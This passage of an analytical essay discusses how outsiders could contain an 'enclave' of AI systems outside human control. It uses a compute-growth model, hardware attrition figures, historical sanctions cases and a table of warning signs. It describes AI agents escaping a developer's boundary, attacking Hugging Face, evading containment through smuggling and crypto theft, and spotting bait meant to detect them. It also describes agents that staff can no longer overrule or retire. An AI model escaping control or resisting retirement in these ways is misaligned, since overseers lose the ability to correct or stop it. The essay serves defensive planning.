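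Buterin's argument fits a localized loss of control better than the scenario he was answering. People outside the boundary still control their police, laboratories and networks, which meets his first condition, and they have time to act on a warning. The weak point is the assumption that defenders will have AI as good as the enclave's. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on the best commercial models blocked the company's analysis, and it had to switch to an open-weight model. If defenders use the same family of models as the enclave, their AI could also have the same fault.

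The case for a temporary boundary has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the enclave improves faster than everyone else. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power stay the same. But if the growth rate itself rises, he said, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead, and the worst case is a sudden leap by one party. Forethought similarly concludes that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only if it tried hard.

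In most localized losses the leader would be outside the boundary, so accelerating growth would favour containment. The exception is a loss inside a leading AI developer, whose systems may be the most capable anywhere. Cotra's scenario starts there, so it is much more serious than a loss in an island state with an old customs platform. If the AI escapes that boundary and spreads worldwide, outsiders may be unable to stop it. Vermeer found no existing tool that would reliably do so.

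### A growth model for an enclave

Suppose an enclave starts with 1% of the world's computing power, so its ratio to the rest is 1 to 99. If that ratio is multiplied by g each year, the enclave reaches half of the total after

ln 99 ÷ ln g years.

| Yearly multiplier of the ratio (g) | Years to reach 10% of the total | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
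| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The multiplier describes growth relative to everyone else. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, an enclave with g at 5 would have to grow almost tenfold in its first year. With physical chips, that would mean acquiring about 9% of all the chips made that year, 36% in the next and 91% in the third. Purchases on that scale would be obvious, and they could continue only if chipmakers kept selling or the enclave captured their factories. With g at 1.5, the enclave would need only about 2% of production in the first year and 3% in the second, which smugglers might be able to supply. Slow growth is therefore harder to detect and more plausible, although by the eleventh year it too would require more than half of all new chips.

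If outsiders stop the supply of chips completely, the enclave shrinks at a rate that depends on how long its hardware lasts. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9% a year, and half the chips would be gone after a little over seven years. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, but an enclave without spare parts would be less able to make repairs. Large technology companies write servers off over about five to six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its machines from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly. Those periods are estimates of when a server stops being worth running, and an enclave with nothing better would keep it longer.

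If the enclave lost 9% of its chips each year while the world's total doubled every year, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.1% in three years. But three quarters of its chips would still be working.

### Why share is a poor measure of danger

The enclave can become more dangerous even as its share of the world's computing power falls. If its software needed half as much computing each year as the year before to do the same work, which is slower than the trend Epoch AI measured, then after three years the surviving chips would do six times as much work as all its chips did at the start. Outsiders would improve too and would still have nearly all the hardware. But some kinds of harm depend on reaching an absolute level of ability, and the enclave would not need a lead over the defenders if they had left a vulnerability unfixed.

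The starting 1% is also large in absolute terms. If the world had 20 million powerful AI chips, the enclave would have 200,000. If 16 chips could run ten agents, the enclave could run 125,000 agents at once, about a hundred times the number that exchanged messages in OpenAI's package store. Around 700 agents were enough to break into Hugging Face.

The danger depends more on what the systems can reach than on how many there are. An enclave with a tenth of the world's chips and no outbound connection may be less dangerous than one with a thousandth whose agents still run other countries' payment systems. The growth model also leaves out computers that the enclave rents, steals or reaches through customers. The enclave's share of the world's chips helps predict how long it can keep up in a contest of research or production, but it is much less useful for predicting the damage from a single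 attack.

### States that outsiders have contained for decades

Outsiders can keep up pressure on a contained state for decades. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that firm containment would eventually lead Soviet power to soften or break up. The Soviet Union dissolved 44 years later, after spreading its influence to several new countries, and historians still argue about how much containment contributed to its collapse. Cuba has been under an American embargo since 1962, and its government has neither fallen nor become a danger to the United States on its own.

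North Korea is the most worrying comparison. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on it since 2006, yet it has built a nuclear arsenal. China accounts for the great majority of its recorded trade. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and American courts have convicted people who helped its programmers pose as workers based in the United States. An AI enclave could get around containment in the same ways, by trading with a neighbour that would rather trade than isolate it, stealing cryptocurrency, and paying helpers abroad who may not know whom they work for.

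Transnistria shows how much an enclave can depend on one supplier. This strip of Moldova has run itself since the early 1990s with Russian support and nearly free Russian gas. When the gas stopped on 1 January 2025, homes lost heating and hot water within days and most industry shut down. A month later the European Union paid for emergency gas. Outsiders who cut supplies to an AI-controlled enclave where people live would face the same pressure to restore them, even if the cutoff was working.

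The record suggests that persistence is the normal course for a contained state, but it transfers poorly to AI in several respects:

- States change from within, because leaders die, officials lose faith and the public wants a better life. Copies of a model do not age, and a new generation of them need not disagree with the last.
- Governments usually have something to lose, which makes threats work. Nobody knows whether a threat would restrain an AI system.
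- A contained state grows at the speed of an economy. An AI enclave with a supply of chips could grow several times faster, so a boundary might have years to fail where sanctions had decades.
- An enclave without chip factories is more dependent on imports than any of these states.

A large country with its own chip industry would be the hardest enclave to contain, because it would remove the last of these differences. Military force would be a poor fallback. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

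### Signs that a boundary is holding or failing

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an enclave, but they can measure what crosses its edge:

| What outsiders can measure | Boundary probably holding | Boundary probably failing |
|---|---|---|
| Price of AI chips inside, compared with outside | Gap stays wide | Gap narrows as smuggled chips arrive |
| Electricity use and heat from data centres | Falls as hardware wears out | Stays level or rises |
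| Intrusions abroad that trace back to the enclave | Few, with known methods | New methods, or intruders who seem to know the defenders' plans |
| Exemptions from isolation | Few, each with an end date | More each year, with beneficiaries lobbying to keep them |
| Outside firms that rely on the enclave's products | Fewer over time | More over time |
| Time to cut a remaining link in a drill | Steady or shorter | Longer, or operators refuse to take part |

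None of these signs is reliable alone. A narrowing price gap may mean that the enclave wants fewer chips, and steady electricity use may come from nearby factories. A change in several signs at once is much better evidence. Outsiders can collect some of this evidence without the enclave's cooperation, because satellites can record heat from cooling equipment and foreign network operators can measure traffic at their end of a cable.

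A lack of visible activity shouldn't count as a good sign, because an AI system preparing to spread would also show none. Outsiders can test for hidden routes out of the enclave by planting bait. They might leave working but worthless access keys in files that only the enclave's systems can read, then watch for their use abroad. Any such use proves that something has crossed the boundary. If no key is used, the boundary may be sound, or the system may have recognised the bait.

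For a firm, the most telling sign is whether staff can still overrule its AI agents. If staff can refuse an agent's request for new permissions, retire a model on the planned date and read the monitoring logs without the agents' help, the loss of control is probably shrinking. If all of these now require the agents' cooperation, customers should start treating the firm's products as part of the area outside human control, even if nothing has visibly escaped.
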